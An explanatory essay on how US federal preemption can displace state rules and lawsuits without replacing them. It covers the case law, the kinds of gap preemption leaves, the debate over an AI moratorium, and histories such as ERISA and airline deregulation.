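# What happens when federal preemption displaces state technology rules without replacing them

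## What preemption is and what kinds of gap it can leave

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Preemption shapes the rules for most large American industries, including drugs, banking, air travel and tobacco, and since 2025 Congress has debated extending it to artificial intelligence.

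In federal preemption, Congress or a federal agency usually writes a national rule, and conflicting state rules no longer apply. Sometimes no equivalent federal rule replaces the state rules. The law professor Jonathan Nash calls the extreme version null preemption, in which the states may not regulate and the federal government does not. In milder versions, an agency may still regulate a product while people injured by the product lose the right to sue, or a federal rule may stay unchanged for decades while the science advances. The effects on safety and on injured people depend heavily on which part of the protection is lost.

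### How federal law overrides state law

State law consists of statutes and regulations, which legislatures and agencies write, and common law, which judges build up case by case. Common law includes tort liability, the duty to compensate people one has wrongfully injured. Mermin (2009), in *Preemption*, a guide for public-health officials, separates preemption aimed at legislatures from preemption aimed at courts. The distinction matters because every state has tort law, whether or not its legislature has ever thought about the product in question. A federal ban on state statutes affects only the states that have passed one or would have, while a ban that reaches tort law displaces existing law in all fifty states as soon as it takes effect.

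Preemption is express when Congress writes the override into a statute. The federal pesticide law, for example, forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. It is implied when a court infers the override. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, describe two forms of the implied kind:

- Field preemption: federal regulation is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that courts conclude Congress left the states no room. In 1941 the Supreme Court set aside a Pennsylvania law that made foreigners register with the state, because Congress already had a complete registration system. Even state laws that agree with the federal ones fall.
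- Conflict preemption: a company cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs a federal aim. The Court's own illustration of the first is a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on those with less than 8%, which together leave no avocado that anyone may sell.

Under the impossibility test, two people with the same injury from the same drug may have different rights to sue, depending on who made the pill. In 2009 the Court let a patient sue a brand-name maker over inadequate warnings, because the company could strengthen its label without waiting for approval. In 2011 it barred such suits against generic makers, because federal law requires a generic drug to carry the same label as the brand-name original and the generic maker cannot change it alone.

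Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace state health and safety law unless it made that intent clear. They apply this presumption unevenly, as Adkins and colleagues show. After a 2016 Supreme Court decision, several federal appeals courts stopped applying it to express preemption clauses. A drafter who leaves a clause's scope vague therefore can't count on judges to read it narrowly.

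### Floors, ceilings and savings clauses

A federal floor lets states set stricter rules. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, states may set tougher water quality standards than the federal ones, and have done so. A federal ceiling blocks stricter state rules, so a state can require the word "poison" in red letters on a pesticide only if the federal regulator requires the same. The term "ceiling" has stuck, though Mermin points out that it is slightly misleading, since such a clause also blocks weaker state rules.

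Many statutes also contain a savings clause, a provision listing the state laws or lawsuits that the statute does not preempt. Under the clause in the federal boat-safety act, a manufacturer that meets federal standards can still be liable at common law. In 2002 the Supreme Court relied partly on that clause when it let an injury suit over a boat go ahead.

These clauses protect less than their wording suggests. The federal car-safety statute has a very similar one, and in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Court agreed that it kept the statute's express preemption clause from barring a suit over a missing driver's airbag. The Court still barred the suit, because regulators had wanted carmakers to choose among a mix of restraints and a verdict requiring airbags would have obstructed that plan. In 2011 the Court let a suit over the type of rear seatbelt proceed, because the choice regulators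 had left open there was a minor matter of design and cost. So a federal rule can act as a ceiling on state law even if nobody wrote it as one, and companies and injured people may learn this only from a court.

### Why a jury verdict can count as a state rule

Preemption clauses often bar state "requirements", and it isn't obvious that a lawsuit imposes one. A jury can order a company to pay money, but the company doesn't have to redesign anything and could carry on as before.

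The Supreme Court treats tort liability as a state requirement because liability presupposes a duty. A negligence verdict means that a company broke a rule of state law, and damages exist partly to make companies follow that rule. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery, the Court held that the word "requirements" includes common-law duties unless Congress indicates otherwise. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, thought tort duties deserved preservation even less than state statutes did. He argued that a legislature or an agency can weigh the lives a device saves against the deaths it causes, while a jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", because the patients who benefited are not in the courtroom. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but called this the Court's own policy argument, since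 he found nothing in the statute's history to suggest that Congress thought lawsuits were holding devices back. Stevens has the stronger argument about the history, but whether juries push manufacturers too far is a factual question that reading the statute cannot settle.

The requirement is the legal duty, though, not the verdict in a lawsuit that enforces it. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005), a lower court had thrown out claims by Texas peanut farmers against a weedkiller maker because losing would "induce" the company to change its label. The Supreme Court rejected that test. A duty to design a reasonably safe product is not a duty about labels, even if a company that loses under it then rewrites the label. A clause about labeling can therefore bar failure-to-warn claims, which allege that a product lacked a warning it should have carried, but it does not bar design claims.

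Failure-to-warn claims can also survive preemption. If a clause bars only state requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones, a state suit can still enforce the same duty as federal law. Lawyers call this a parallel claim. State law lets injured people recover money for the breach of a duty that federal law already imposes.

The dispute is now over how closely the two duties must match. In June 2026 the Court decided *Monsanto v. Durnell*, about a Missouri man who developed cancer after using the weedkiller Roundup, which carried no cancer warning, for twenty years. According to Texas A&M AgriLife's *US Supreme Court* (2026), both sides accepted that tort duties are labeling requirements. They disagreed about whether the federal duty came from the particular label that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved or from the statute's general command that labels carry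 adequate warnings. Seven justices chose the approved label, and the claim failed.

### What lawsuits do

The most obvious function of tort liability is to compensate injured people. According to The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026), Monsanto has settled more than 100,000 Roundup claims for about $11 billion. That averages roughly $110,000 per claim. Liability also deters harm, because a company that expects to pay such sums has a reason to prevent the injuries, even where no regulator has asked it to.

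Lawsuits can also reveal what a company knew about a danger and when, because each side can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath before trial. A regulator who relies on what companies submit may never see those documents. The public may not see them either if a judge seals them or the parties settle early. The Supreme Court said in *Bates* that suits over injuries nobody had yet traced to a pesticide can also expose new dangers, and that the maker or the EPA may then revise the label.

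The opposing argument is that juries should not set national standards one trial at a time. Monsanto's lawyer Paul Clement told the justices in *Durnell* that "you shouldn't let a single Missouri jury second-guess" the EPA's judgment, as quoted in WPLN's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability*. His argument is strongest where an agency has closely examined the exact risk in dispute and continues to review it, but it loses most of its force where no agency has examined the risk.

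### Four kinds of gap

When preemption removes a state rule or a lawsuit, what goes missing can be any of four things, and they call for different repairs.

A *no-rule* gap exists when neither level of government regulates the conduct. In a hypothetical from Mermin, a federal law against trans fats also voids every local law on food additives, so the other additives lose their local rules without gaining federal ones.

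A *no-remedy* gap exists when a federal rule remains but injured people have no way to claim compensation. For example, if the Food and Drug Administration fully reviewed a catheter and the maker built it exactly as approved, a patient hurt by it cannot recover under state law for a flaw in its design. Congress created no federal compensation to replace the state claim, as Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted in her *Riegel* dissent.

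An *outdated-rule* gap occurs when the federal rule no longer reflects current knowledge. Congress once set the wording of cigarette warnings by statute, so the warnings could not be updated for new medical findings until Congress voted again.

The last is the *unchecked-rule* gap, where a rule exists but nobody verifies compliance or enforces it. In 1979 the EPA stopped routinely checking whether pesticides worked, so it could register a weedkiller without testing a false claim on the label about its performance. The peanut farmers in *Bates* sued over such a claim. If the company had won, the federal ban on misleading labels would have remained in force, but almost nobody would have been in a position to catch the violation.

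These kinds of gap overlap. An agency can let a rule become outdated and also neglect to enforce it, and a statute that bars lawsuits removes one way of finding out.

### A worked example

The effect of preemption depends heavily on its type, as a hypothetical product shows. If its maker takes no precautions, the product will injure 100 people at a cost of $200,000 each, or $20 million in total. A guard costs $3 million and prevents 60 of the injuries. A sensor costs another $4 million and prevents 30 more. A full redesign costs a further $5 million and prevents the last 10. The guard and the sensor are worth adding because they avert $12 million and $6 million of harm. The redesign is not, on these figures, because it averts only $2 million.

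The first case is a federal floor, where the federal rule requires the guard and injured people can still sue under state law. If courts make the maker pay for every injury, it adds the sensor even though no rule requires it, because the sensor costs $4 million, less than the $6 million the maker would otherwise owe. It skips the redesign and pays $2 million to the ten people still hurt.

In the next case, there is a federal ceiling, and an active regulator who has studied the product requires both the guard and the sensor. The maker spends the same $7 million, and the same ten people get hurt. Those people, their health insurers or public programs pay the $2 million.

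Under a bare ban on state law, with no federal rule, the law gives the maker no reason to spend anything.

| | Maker spends on prevention | Harm averted | Harm the maker pays for | Harm the injured bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal floor, lawsuits allowed | $7 million | $18 million | $2 million | $0 |
| Federal ceiling, active regulator | $7 million | $18 million | $0 | $2 million |
| Bare ban on state law | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20 million |

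The floor looks best here partly because the courts in the example never make mistakes. If only half of the injured recover damages, the sensor saves the maker $3 million but costs $4 million, so the maker adds only the guard and 40 people get hurt. The ceiling with its alert regulator does better. If juries instead award three times the true loss, the redesign saves the maker $6 million in damages for $5 million, and the maker either spends more than the harm justifies or pulls the product, which is what Scalia worried about. Regulators make mistakes too. If the regulator knows only about the guard, the ceiling leaves 40 people with $8 million in losses and no way to recover them in court.

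Even if a federal law barred state rules and lawsuits and put nothing in their place, companies would still spend something on safety, because customers and insurers want to avoid injuries whatever the law says. But the ban would be better than leaving state law in place only if those private pressures prevented nearly all the harm that state law would have, or if the state rules and lawsuits would have cost more, in precautions and lost products, than the harm they averted. Both are possible, but the nuisance of fifty sets of state rules doesn't establish either one.

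### How a moratorium differs

The bare ban in the example has no end date, whereas a moratorium stops states from making or enforcing their laws for a fixed period. The proposed AI moratorium that the Senate rejected 99–1 in 2025 would have lasted five or ten years. Alvarez (2025) writes that preemption replaces state statutes with federal ones, while a moratorium pauses state authority and need not put any federal standard in its place. The report, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, was written for the Center for American Progress, which opposed the proposal.

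Ordinary preemption, like a moratorium, can displace state rules without replacing them. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, permanently barred state laws on fares, routes and services so that states would not re-regulate what Congress had just deregulated. A moratorium is itself a kind of preemption, since it also draws its force from the Supremacy Clause. It differs from ordinary preemption in that the state laws stay on the books and can take effect again when the period ends, unless Congress renews the ban.

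A moratorium must also meet the same constitutional requirement as any other preemption. Congress may regulate people and companies, but it may not give orders to state legislatures. Adkins and colleagues explain that the airline statute meets this requirement because, although its text forbids states to enact certain laws, the Supreme Court reads it as giving airlines a federal right to operate free of those laws. A moratorium must be open to a similar reading.

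The nouns in a preemption clause also matter. The boat-safety act preempts any differing state "law or regulation", and the Court read that phrase as not covering injury suits. A moratorium on state "requirements" would probably cover them. If the invented product injured 100 people every year, a five-year ban that covered lawsuits would leave the injured to bear $100 million of losses. Whether someone hurt in the second year could sue in the sixth would depend on whether the drafters had addressed the question.

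## Arguments over removing state rules without a federal rule

A bare ban on state law looks terrible in the example of the product with the guard and the sensor, but only because both precautions were worth their cost. States also pass bad rules, so anyone who opposes bare bans in general has to explain why Congress should leave even a doubtful state rule in place until it has a replacement. Nash (2010) tries to do this in *Null Preemption*.

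### Why Nash and Glicksman distrust an empty field

In Nash's main example, the EPA refused to let states limit greenhouse gases from vehicles while arguing that it could not, or would not, limit them itself. Nash argues that even if a state has no good reason to regulate, barring its rules without setting a federal one offends its sovereign prerogative to protect its own citizens, which is part of how the federal system works. His argument is about who is entitled to decide, so it doesn't depend on the state deciding well.

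Nash's next argument may be more persuasive to readers who care little for state sovereignty. He thinks that in most cases the state does have a reason to regulate an activity, but federal officials disagree that it needs regulating. Null preemption settles the dispute in the federal officials' favor without requiring them to write a rule that anyone could examine.

Nash does allow an exception, for example where state regulation imposes costs on other states and a national rule would cost more than it is worth. Suppose a state rule brings the state's residents $50 million in benefits and costs them $20 million, while people elsewhere pay another $100 million. The legislature has reason to pass it because residents gain $30 million, although the country as a whole loses $70 million. That loss justifies overriding the state, but a cheaper national rule might still deliver most of the benefit,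 in which case Congress should write one. Having no rule is best only if every possible national rule would cost more than it is worth. If the whole $120 million fell on the state's own residents, the exception would not apply, since they could vote the rule out.

Null preemption had been rare when Nash wrote, but he expected it to become more common. He attributes both its rarity and its expected growth to the incentives of officials and interest groups. One plausible explanation is that companies seeking preemption from Congress usually need the votes of members who want regulation, and those members ask for a federal rule in return. An agency can claim that its own inaction displaces state law without making such a bargain. Nash calls such claims "back door" assertions and argues that even people who generally trust agencies to preempt state law should be wary of them. He wants Congress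 to limit the practice by statute and courts to be skeptical when an agency asserts null preemption without any sign that Congress agreed.

Glicksman (2007), in *Nothing is Real*, had already reached a similar position, also with climate change in mind. He separates the question of what Congress should do from how courts should interpret what it has done. If the federal government doesn't regulate an activity, he argues, courts should never infer from a clash of policies that Congress has occupied the field. They should find implied preemption only if Congress explicitly gave an agency the power to override state law and the agency has used that power clearly and persuasively. An agency with no jurisdiction over the activity can't preempt state law, and courts should not defer to agencies on how far federal law preempts.

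Glicksman's advice to Congress is looser than Nash's. He would let Congress bar state rules without replacing them if those rules inappropriately harm other states, or if federal policy works best with no regulation at all. The second exception could be very broad, because Congress could make that claim about almost any industry. A state tax on internet access fits Nash's example poorly, since it falls mostly on the state's own residents, but Congress could still say that its policy of encouraging internet use works best without the tax. The exception therefore limits Congress only if someone checks whether the federal policy really needs the absence of regulation.

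### The case for leaving an activity unregulated

Congress sometimes removes state rules without replacing them because it wants an area left unregulated. It deregulated airline fares in 1978 because it expected competition to serve passengers better than regulators had, and the ban on state fare rules kept states from undoing that decision.

Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, opposed the proposed AI moratorium but accepted that deregulatory preemption can be wise. He cites the airline law and the Internet Tax Freedom Act, because each covered a narrow, well-understood category of state law and reflected a specific decision by Congress that neither level of government should regulate there. The airline law did not displace state laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning or pilot licensing, and Congress had decades of experience with air travel when it passed that law.

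Even a narrow ban on state rules can reach further than people expected. In August 2022, after waves of flight cancellations and delays, 38 state attorneys general told Congress that the Department of Transportation was not protecting passengers adequately. They asked for authority to enforce state and federal consumer-protection laws against airlines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* (2023).

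A law that deregulates prices does not necessarily deregulate safety. In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II* (2026), freight brokers argued that a federal trucking deregulation law shielded them from an injury suit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, relying on the law's safety exception. According to Oyez, Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the case was closer than the majority did, but he joined the result because Congress had sought economic deregulation, not safety deregulation.

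Another argument for federal action is that one state's law can burden the other 49. State legislators answer to their own voters, but if a company finds it cheapest to build one version of a product for the whole country, the strictest large state can in effect set the national rule. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, consider Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food the clearest example of Congress reacting to a single outlier. Experts broadly agreed that these foods posed no additional risk, and many thought prominent labels would confuse shoppers. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Barack Obama signed a statute overriding it.

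In their view, this was justified only if the outlier state's rule was also substantively flawed and had a real prospect of becoming the national standard. Vermont's law met both conditions, since about half the states had similar bills or ballot measures pending. But Congress replaced Vermont's label with a much weaker federal one, so the best example of a state imposing its preferences on everyone else is not an example of null preemption.

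The most popular argument for preemption rests on economies of scale. Some products, such as airliners, drugs and large AI models, cost a lot to develop but comparatively little to supply to one more customer. Suppose that complying with one rule costs a developer $5 million in design and testing, regardless of how many customers it has. Complying with fifty incompatible rules would cost $250 million, compared with $5 million for one national rule. Fragmentation does further damage in telecommunications and payments, where a service is worth less to everyone if its parts don't connect.

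This is a strong argument for having one rule, but a much weaker one for having none. In the example, moving from fifty rules to one saves $245 million, and moving from one to zero saves only the last $5 million. Whether to keep the last rule depends on how much harm it prevents, not on scale economies. People who cite the patchwork of state laws to defend a ban on state rules without a federal replacement have usually made the case for a federal standard instead.

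Scalia's argument about juries is best tested on a case where an expert body had studied both sides of the question. In July 1995 Jeanne Sprietsma fell from a ski boat on a lake between Kentucky and Tennessee, and the propeller killed her. Her husband sued Mercury Marine, which made the motor, for selling it without a propeller guard. A jury in such a case sees a woman whom a guard might have saved, but not the swimmers a guard might hurt. A Coast Guard advisory panel had spent 18 months studying propeller guards and found that they might prevent cutting injuries but could cause more blunt ones, because a guard makes the underwater part of the boat larger. Guards also slowed boats, and no simple design fitted every boat and motor.

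The worry about juries is reasonable where someone has weighed both sides, as the panel had, but it gives little support to banning lawsuits without a replacement rule when no regulator has studied the products.

Early rules can also lock an industry into a bad path, and Bullock concedes that this strengthens the case for preempting states early. But he replies that nobody can divide authority sensibly that soon. Early power plants had to be within a few miles of their customers, and towns did most of the regulating. Alternating current later let power travel across state lines, and in 1935 Congress took over regulation of interstate wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. A ten-year ban on state electricity law in the 1880s would have left federal officials licensing electricians and deciding where to bury power lines. This reply works well against a broad ban, but largely doesn't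 apply to a ban confined to one familiar kind of state law.

### State laws as pressure on Congress

Hills (2007), in *Against Preemption*, defends state laws for their effect on Congress rather than on their merits. Members of Congress represent a huge and varied population. They tend to avoid divisive subjects or hand them to agencies while concentrating on services for constituents. When a state passes a law regulating business, the affected companies ask Congress to preempt it, and Congress has to debate a subject it would have preferred to avoid.

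Hills would make businesses ask Congress for preemption because they have a steadier incentive to seek it than their opponents have to resist it. If judges read an unclear statute as preempting state law, companies get what they want without asking. A narrow reading means they have to ask openly, and their opponents tend to fight through publicity rather than committee procedure, so voters are more likely to hear about the issue.

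Hills wrote about how judges should read unclear statutes, but his reasoning also applies to Congress. A moratorium gives companies relief from state rules that they would otherwise have had to bargain for, which removes their main reason to accept a federal rule.

Two past cases give some support to the view that state rules lead industries to seek federal ones. California set the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s, and carmakers at first argued that California was a special case whose limits nobody else needed to adopt. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the industry began calling for national standards only when other states, including New York and Pennsylvania, considered their own limits. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965 and preempted state standards in 1967, with a waiver for California. Something similar happened with food labels in the late 1980s.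 Manufacturers facing many state bills asked Congress for preemption, and Congress granted it together with strict federal rules that states could enforce but not change.

Vermont's label law shows that the same pressure can produce a weak federal rule. These are also episodes in which Congress acted. State laws that companies quietly adapted to, and that never led to federal action, would not appear in a history of federal preemption.

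Hills's mechanism, in which pressure from the states leads to a federal rule, also works only if people who want such a rule can block anything less. Companies under pressure from state laws want relief from those laws, and they will accept a ban on them with no federal rule if they can get one. Forty-one states passed 107 laws on AI in 2024, and the proposal that reached the Senate the next year was a moratorium. Supporters of a federal rule can often block such a proposal in the Senate, because the minority can filibuster ordinary bills. Bullock calculated in November 2025 that a new moratorium would need seven Democratic votes to pass as an ordinary bill, and he expected its sponsors to have to attach some substantive federal policy.

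### When removing state law first might work

The reverse of Hills's argument holds only if Congress is more likely to write a rule once the state laws are gone. That could happen if state laws reduce demand for a federal rule. Californians whose own legislature already protects them may not press their members of Congress for a national rule, and a ban on state laws would give them a reason to. But they would have to blame Congress for the gap and keep up the pressure against companies that were now content with the law as it stood. If Hills is right about which side lobbies more consistently, removing state laws is unlikely to lead to a federal one.

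A disaster could push Congress to act even without a wave of state laws. Congress passed the 1976 medical device law partly in response to high-profile accidents. It created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission after a fatal reactor accident in Idaho in 1961 and a partial meltdown in Michigan in 1966, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount. But something has to go wrong first, and in the nuclear case Congress was replacing an existing federal regulator.

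A moratorium with an expiry date looks more promising. If it lasts two years and renewing it takes the votes of members who want a federal rule, companies have a reason to bargain before state law returns. This is Hills's mechanism with a delay. A ten-year ban would greatly weaken the mechanism, since few executives or legislators plan that far ahead, and the mechanism would fail altogether if Congress could renew the ban by adding a line to a spending bill.

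Companies might also want a federal rule for other reasons, perhaps because customers will not trust an uncertified product. In that case they would have wanted the rule even with state laws in force, and the ban would not have increased their support for it. Most of these arguments remain untested because Congress has usually supplied a federal rule when it preempted state law, but the little evidence available supports Hills.

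### How far Congress can go

The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Puerto Rico v. Isla Petroleum* (1988) that Congress may deliberately leave a field without federal or state rules, but must say so in a statute. A 1973 law, passed during the oil crisis, had required the president to control petroleum prices and preempted conflicting state controls. The president's authority expired in 1981. In 1986, Puerto Rico capped fuel wholesalers' profit margins and barred them from passing a new tax on to retailers. Oil companies sued, arguing that by ending federal controls Congress had chosen a free market that Puerto Rico could not disturb.

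No justice accepted the argument. Scalia, writing for the Court, agreed that the Constitution lets Congress impose a free market on the states. But the companies' only evidence that Congress had done so was a preemption clause tied to the expired controls and favorable remarks in the legislative history, and he wrote that "unenacted approvals, beliefs, and desires are not laws."

The decision still lets a court infer preemption from silence if Congress keeps a comprehensive program running and deliberately leaves part of the field uncontrolled. The court may then conclude that the states must leave that part alone too. The Court drew that inference for natural gas in 1986, when a federal regulator had lost jurisdiction over certain gas purchases but the wider scheme survived. A court has no basis for the inference once Congress has left the field altogether, as it had with oil. The present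 justices can be just as insistent on text. In *Montgomery*, the government complained that the plain reading left the trucking statute with an anomaly. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote, as quoted in *The Antipreemption Court*, "Better to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute."

Clear text is not enough to preempt state law, though. A federal statute once forbade states to authorize sports betting, but New Jersey repealed part of its own ban. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down the federal provision. The Court held that a provision preempts state law only if it rests on a power the Constitution gives Congress and is best read as regulating private actors. The betting provision only gave orders to state legislatures. It gave private actors no federal right to take bets, and it imposed no duty on them, since a company that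 opened a betting shop would not have violated it.

Fu and Phillips-Robins read *Murphy* to mean that Congress can't bar state laws in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme regulating private conduct, which would rule out a bare moratorium. The opinion seems to require less. A moratorium modeled on the airline law, giving AI developers a federal right to build and sell systems free of state rules, might well be upheld even if Congress added no duties. This is uncertain because airlines still faced federal constraints, and a right with none attached would be a new case. But *Murphy* probably limits how Congress can word a bare ban more than whether it can enact one.

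### What agencies can do by declining to act

In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mercury Marine's main defense, which was that the Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards and decided in 1990 not to. The Court held that the 1990 decision left the law on propeller guards unchanged. The Coast Guard had concluded only that the accident data did not meet the strict statutory test for a federal regulation and that no single guard suited every boat. A jury could accept both conclusions and still find that this motor on this boat should have had a guard.

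An agency's refusal to regulate can preempt state law only if the agency, with authority from Congress, also decides as a matter of policy that the states should not regulate. The Coast Guard had not done so. The federal rule in *Geier*, which gave carmakers a choice of restraints, reflected such a decision. In the Coast Guard case, the Court also gave limited weight to the industry's interest in uniform rules, which it called important but "not unyielding."

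The boat-safety act let the secretary of transportation avoid gaps by exempting state laws from preemption. Read literally, the act barred any state equipment rule that was not identical to a federal one, even before any federal rules existed. The secretary read it that way too, and the day after the president signed the act in 1971, he exempted every existing state law. He withdrew the exemption only for subjects that the first federal regulations covered, so preemption took effect subject by subject, as federal rules did.

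In 2018 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) gave up power to regulate broadband internet by reclassifying it as an "information service", which took it outside the part of the communications statute that lets the FCC regulate carriers closely. The same order barred states from imposing the rules that the FCC had just repealed, including net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing lawful content. A federal appeals court in Washington struck down that bar in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019; edited reprint, Carolina Academic Press, 2020). The judges held that the FCC cannot preempt state rules where it has no authority to regulate. Congress had declared a policy of keeping the internet "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", but a statement of policy does not delegate power to an agency. Any agency that wanted to displace state AI laws, including the Federal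 Trade Commission, would also need authority from a statute.

Judge Stephen Williams argued in dissent that if states could bring back the repealed rules, the FCC's decision to regulate lightly would be meaningless, and that Congress could not rationally have intended this. The majority replied that the FCC could have kept broadband under its stronger powers and preempted state rules by choosing to use them sparingly, but it could not give up those powers and keep the preemption that came with them. The majority's answer is fair because an agency that keeps its powers can still respond if its light approach fails.

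The ruling stopped the FCC from preempting state laws in a single order, but it did not protect any particular state law. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the decision, *Recent Case*, notes that companies and the FCC can still argue that an individual state law conflicts with federal policy. According to the Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services*, another federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, had already held in 2007 and 2018 that state regulation of an information service conflicted with a federal policy of nonregulation.

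## Times Congress left nothing in place of state law

Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude from the history of new technologies over the past century that Congress usually writes a federal rule when it displaces state law. They add that bargaining over that rule often helps Congress see which state powers it should remove. If they are right, when Congress bans state rules without writing its own, nobody has had to work out how far the ban should reach.

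Nutrition labeling followed the normal pattern, in which Congress replaces state rules with federal ones. The George H.W. Bush administration at first doubted the need for preemption, and state leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. The administration accepted preemption once the bill contained strict rules that states could enforce, so shoppers lost little protection.

When Congress replaced Vermont's label for genetically modified food with a weaker federal one, it also left about five and a half years in which no such label was mandatory anywhere in the country. The statute preempted state labeling laws as soon as President Obama signed it in July 2016, but the federal label became mandatory only in January 2022, after the Department of Agriculture had written the details. The gap probably hurt nobody, because experts saw no added risk in the foods, but a similar gap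 in a law about a dangerous product would be much worse. Under the boat-safety act, by contrast, the secretary of transportation kept state laws in force until each federal rule was ready.

Fu and Phillips-Robins studied only preemption statutes about new technologies. Some of the most important exceptions are in other fields, and the biggest concerns health insurance.

### Employer health plans

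About half of Americans get health coverage through an employer. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) overrides state laws that "relate to" employee benefit plans. Congress was focused mostly on pensions and wrote detailed rules for them. For health plans, the act required disclosure, a fair claims process and management in the members' interest, but originally set almost no rules on what a plan had to cover. A savings clause lets states regulate insurance, including policies that employers buy from insurers. States can't regulate the plan if the employer pays the claims itself, as most large employers do.

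The act's effect on lawsuits became clear only in 1987, in *Pilot Life Insurance Co. v. Dedeaux*. Everate Dedeaux, a Mississippi worker, had injured his back in 1975, and his insurer repeatedly stopped and restarted his disability benefits. He sued under state law, which allowed punitive damages against insurers that handled claims in bad faith. The Supreme Court unanimously held that ERISA barred the suit and that workers could use only the remedies in ERISA. A worker who wins under ERISA gets the unpaid benefit and sometimes legal fees, but no compensation for the harm the refusal to pay caused.

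This gives insurers a bad incentive, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses a $2,000 treatment to ten patients, and one of them sues and wins. The insurer saves $20,000 and pays back $2,000, so it comes out ahead unless the legal fees exceed $18,000. The harm to the patients doesn't enter the calculation, even if each of them loses $300,000 in health and wages. Judge Edward Becker, of the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, thought the incentive was real. In a passage that Carlton Fields, a law firm, reproduces, he wrote that the case law creates a "monetary incentive for HMOs to mistreat" their patients. (HMOs, or health maintenance organizations, are insurers that also manage care.)

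Texas tried to change the incentive with its Health Care Liability Act. Wiggin and Dana's *Recent Supreme Court Rulings Affecting Employer-Sponsored Health Plans* (2004) explains that the act made insurers and managed-care companies pay for harm if they failed to use ordinary care in treatment decisions. Two patients sued under it. Juan Davila's doctor prescribed the painkiller Vioxx, but his insurer, Aetna, would not pay for it until he had tried a cheaper drug, which he said put him in the hospital. Ruby Calad said she suffered complications after her insurer refused to cover the longer hospital stay her surgeon recommended.

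In 2004, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against both of them. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the Court that any state remedy that "duplicates, supplements or supplants" the federal one conflicts with Congress's intent to make the federal remedy exclusive, The New York Times reported. During oral argument, a justice asked why Davila had not bought the Vioxx himself and then sued for the money. His lawyer replied that if Davila had been rich, he would not have needed his employer's plan, according to FindLaw.

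In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila*, Justice Ginsburg agreed that precedent required the result. But she wrote that it left a "regulatory vacuum", because the Court had read ERISA's preemption broadly and its remedies narrowly. Either reading alone would have done much less damage, because plaintiffs would still have had either state suits or generous federal remedies.

The best defense of ERISA is that federal law did not require employers to offer health coverage. A company with workers in forty states may drop or reduce its coverage if it faces forty sets of rules and unpredictable jury awards. Workers who keep their coverage because preemption spares their employer those burdens benefit without knowing it. Aetna, the insurer in Davila's case, may also have acted reasonably. Three months after the ruling, the maker of Vioxx withdrew the drug from sale because it raised the risk of heart attacks.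 A court applying the Texas law could have considered whether Aetna had been careful or had only tried to save money, but under ERISA Davila could not win damages either way.

Congress has filled parts of this gap, mostly slowly. Its quickest fix covered only Hawaii, which had required employers to provide health insurance since 1974. After the courts held that ERISA preempted the requirement, Congress exempted Hawaii in 1983, but essentially froze the state's law as it stood in 1974. In 1996 Congress required plans that cover childbirth to pay for at least 48 hours in the hospital after most births. Both chambers passed bills in 2001 to let patients sue their health plans, but never agreed on a common text. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave most patients, including those in plans that employers fund themselves, the right to appeal a denial to an independent reviewer, who could overturn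 it.

Independent review may be better than a lawsuit for someone who still needs the treatment, because it can happen before the denial causes harm, but it doesn't help someone the denial has already injured. In 2011 the Supreme Court suggested that judges could sometimes order a plan's managers to pay for losses they caused, but lower courts have disagreed about how broadly this applies. The gap that *Pilot Life* exposed therefore remains largely open after 39 years.

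### Airline fares and services

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 better supports the case for removing state rules. Congress had evidence that competition would work, some of it from the states. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were exempt from federal fare regulation, and they charged much less than federally regulated airlines on routes of similar length. Fares adjusted for inflation fell considerably in the decades after 1978, although economists disagree about how much of the drop deregulation caused.

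The law's ban on state rules "relating to" fares, routes or services also applied to consumer protection rules. In 1987 the state attorneys general agreed on airfare advertising guidelines that called for airlines to disclose restrictions clearly and include surcharges in the advertised price. When Texas moved to enforce the guidelines, airlines sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–3 in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). The majority read "relating to" as broadly as the Court had read the similar phrase in ERISA, so Texas could not apply its deceptive advertising law to fare advertisements.

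The Department of Transportation could still punish deceptive advertising, and in 1995 the Court let passengers sue airlines for breaking their own contracts. But passengers lost the states as a second enforcer, along with the right to sue under state consumer-fraud laws. This leaves a gap in protection whenever the department is slow or uninterested. For years, the department let airlines leave government taxes out of the headline price if they listed them separately. It began requiring the full price in 2012, twenty years after *Morales*.

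Two years after the 38 attorneys general complained to Congress about cancellations, Congress wrote a right to refunds for canceled and badly delayed flights into federal law, but did not give states the power to enforce it. Most passengers have probably still gained from the 1978 law, because lower fares are worth more to them than better advertisements. But Congress could have kept the low fares and let states police deception, since a ban on misleading prices doesn't tell an airline what to charge.

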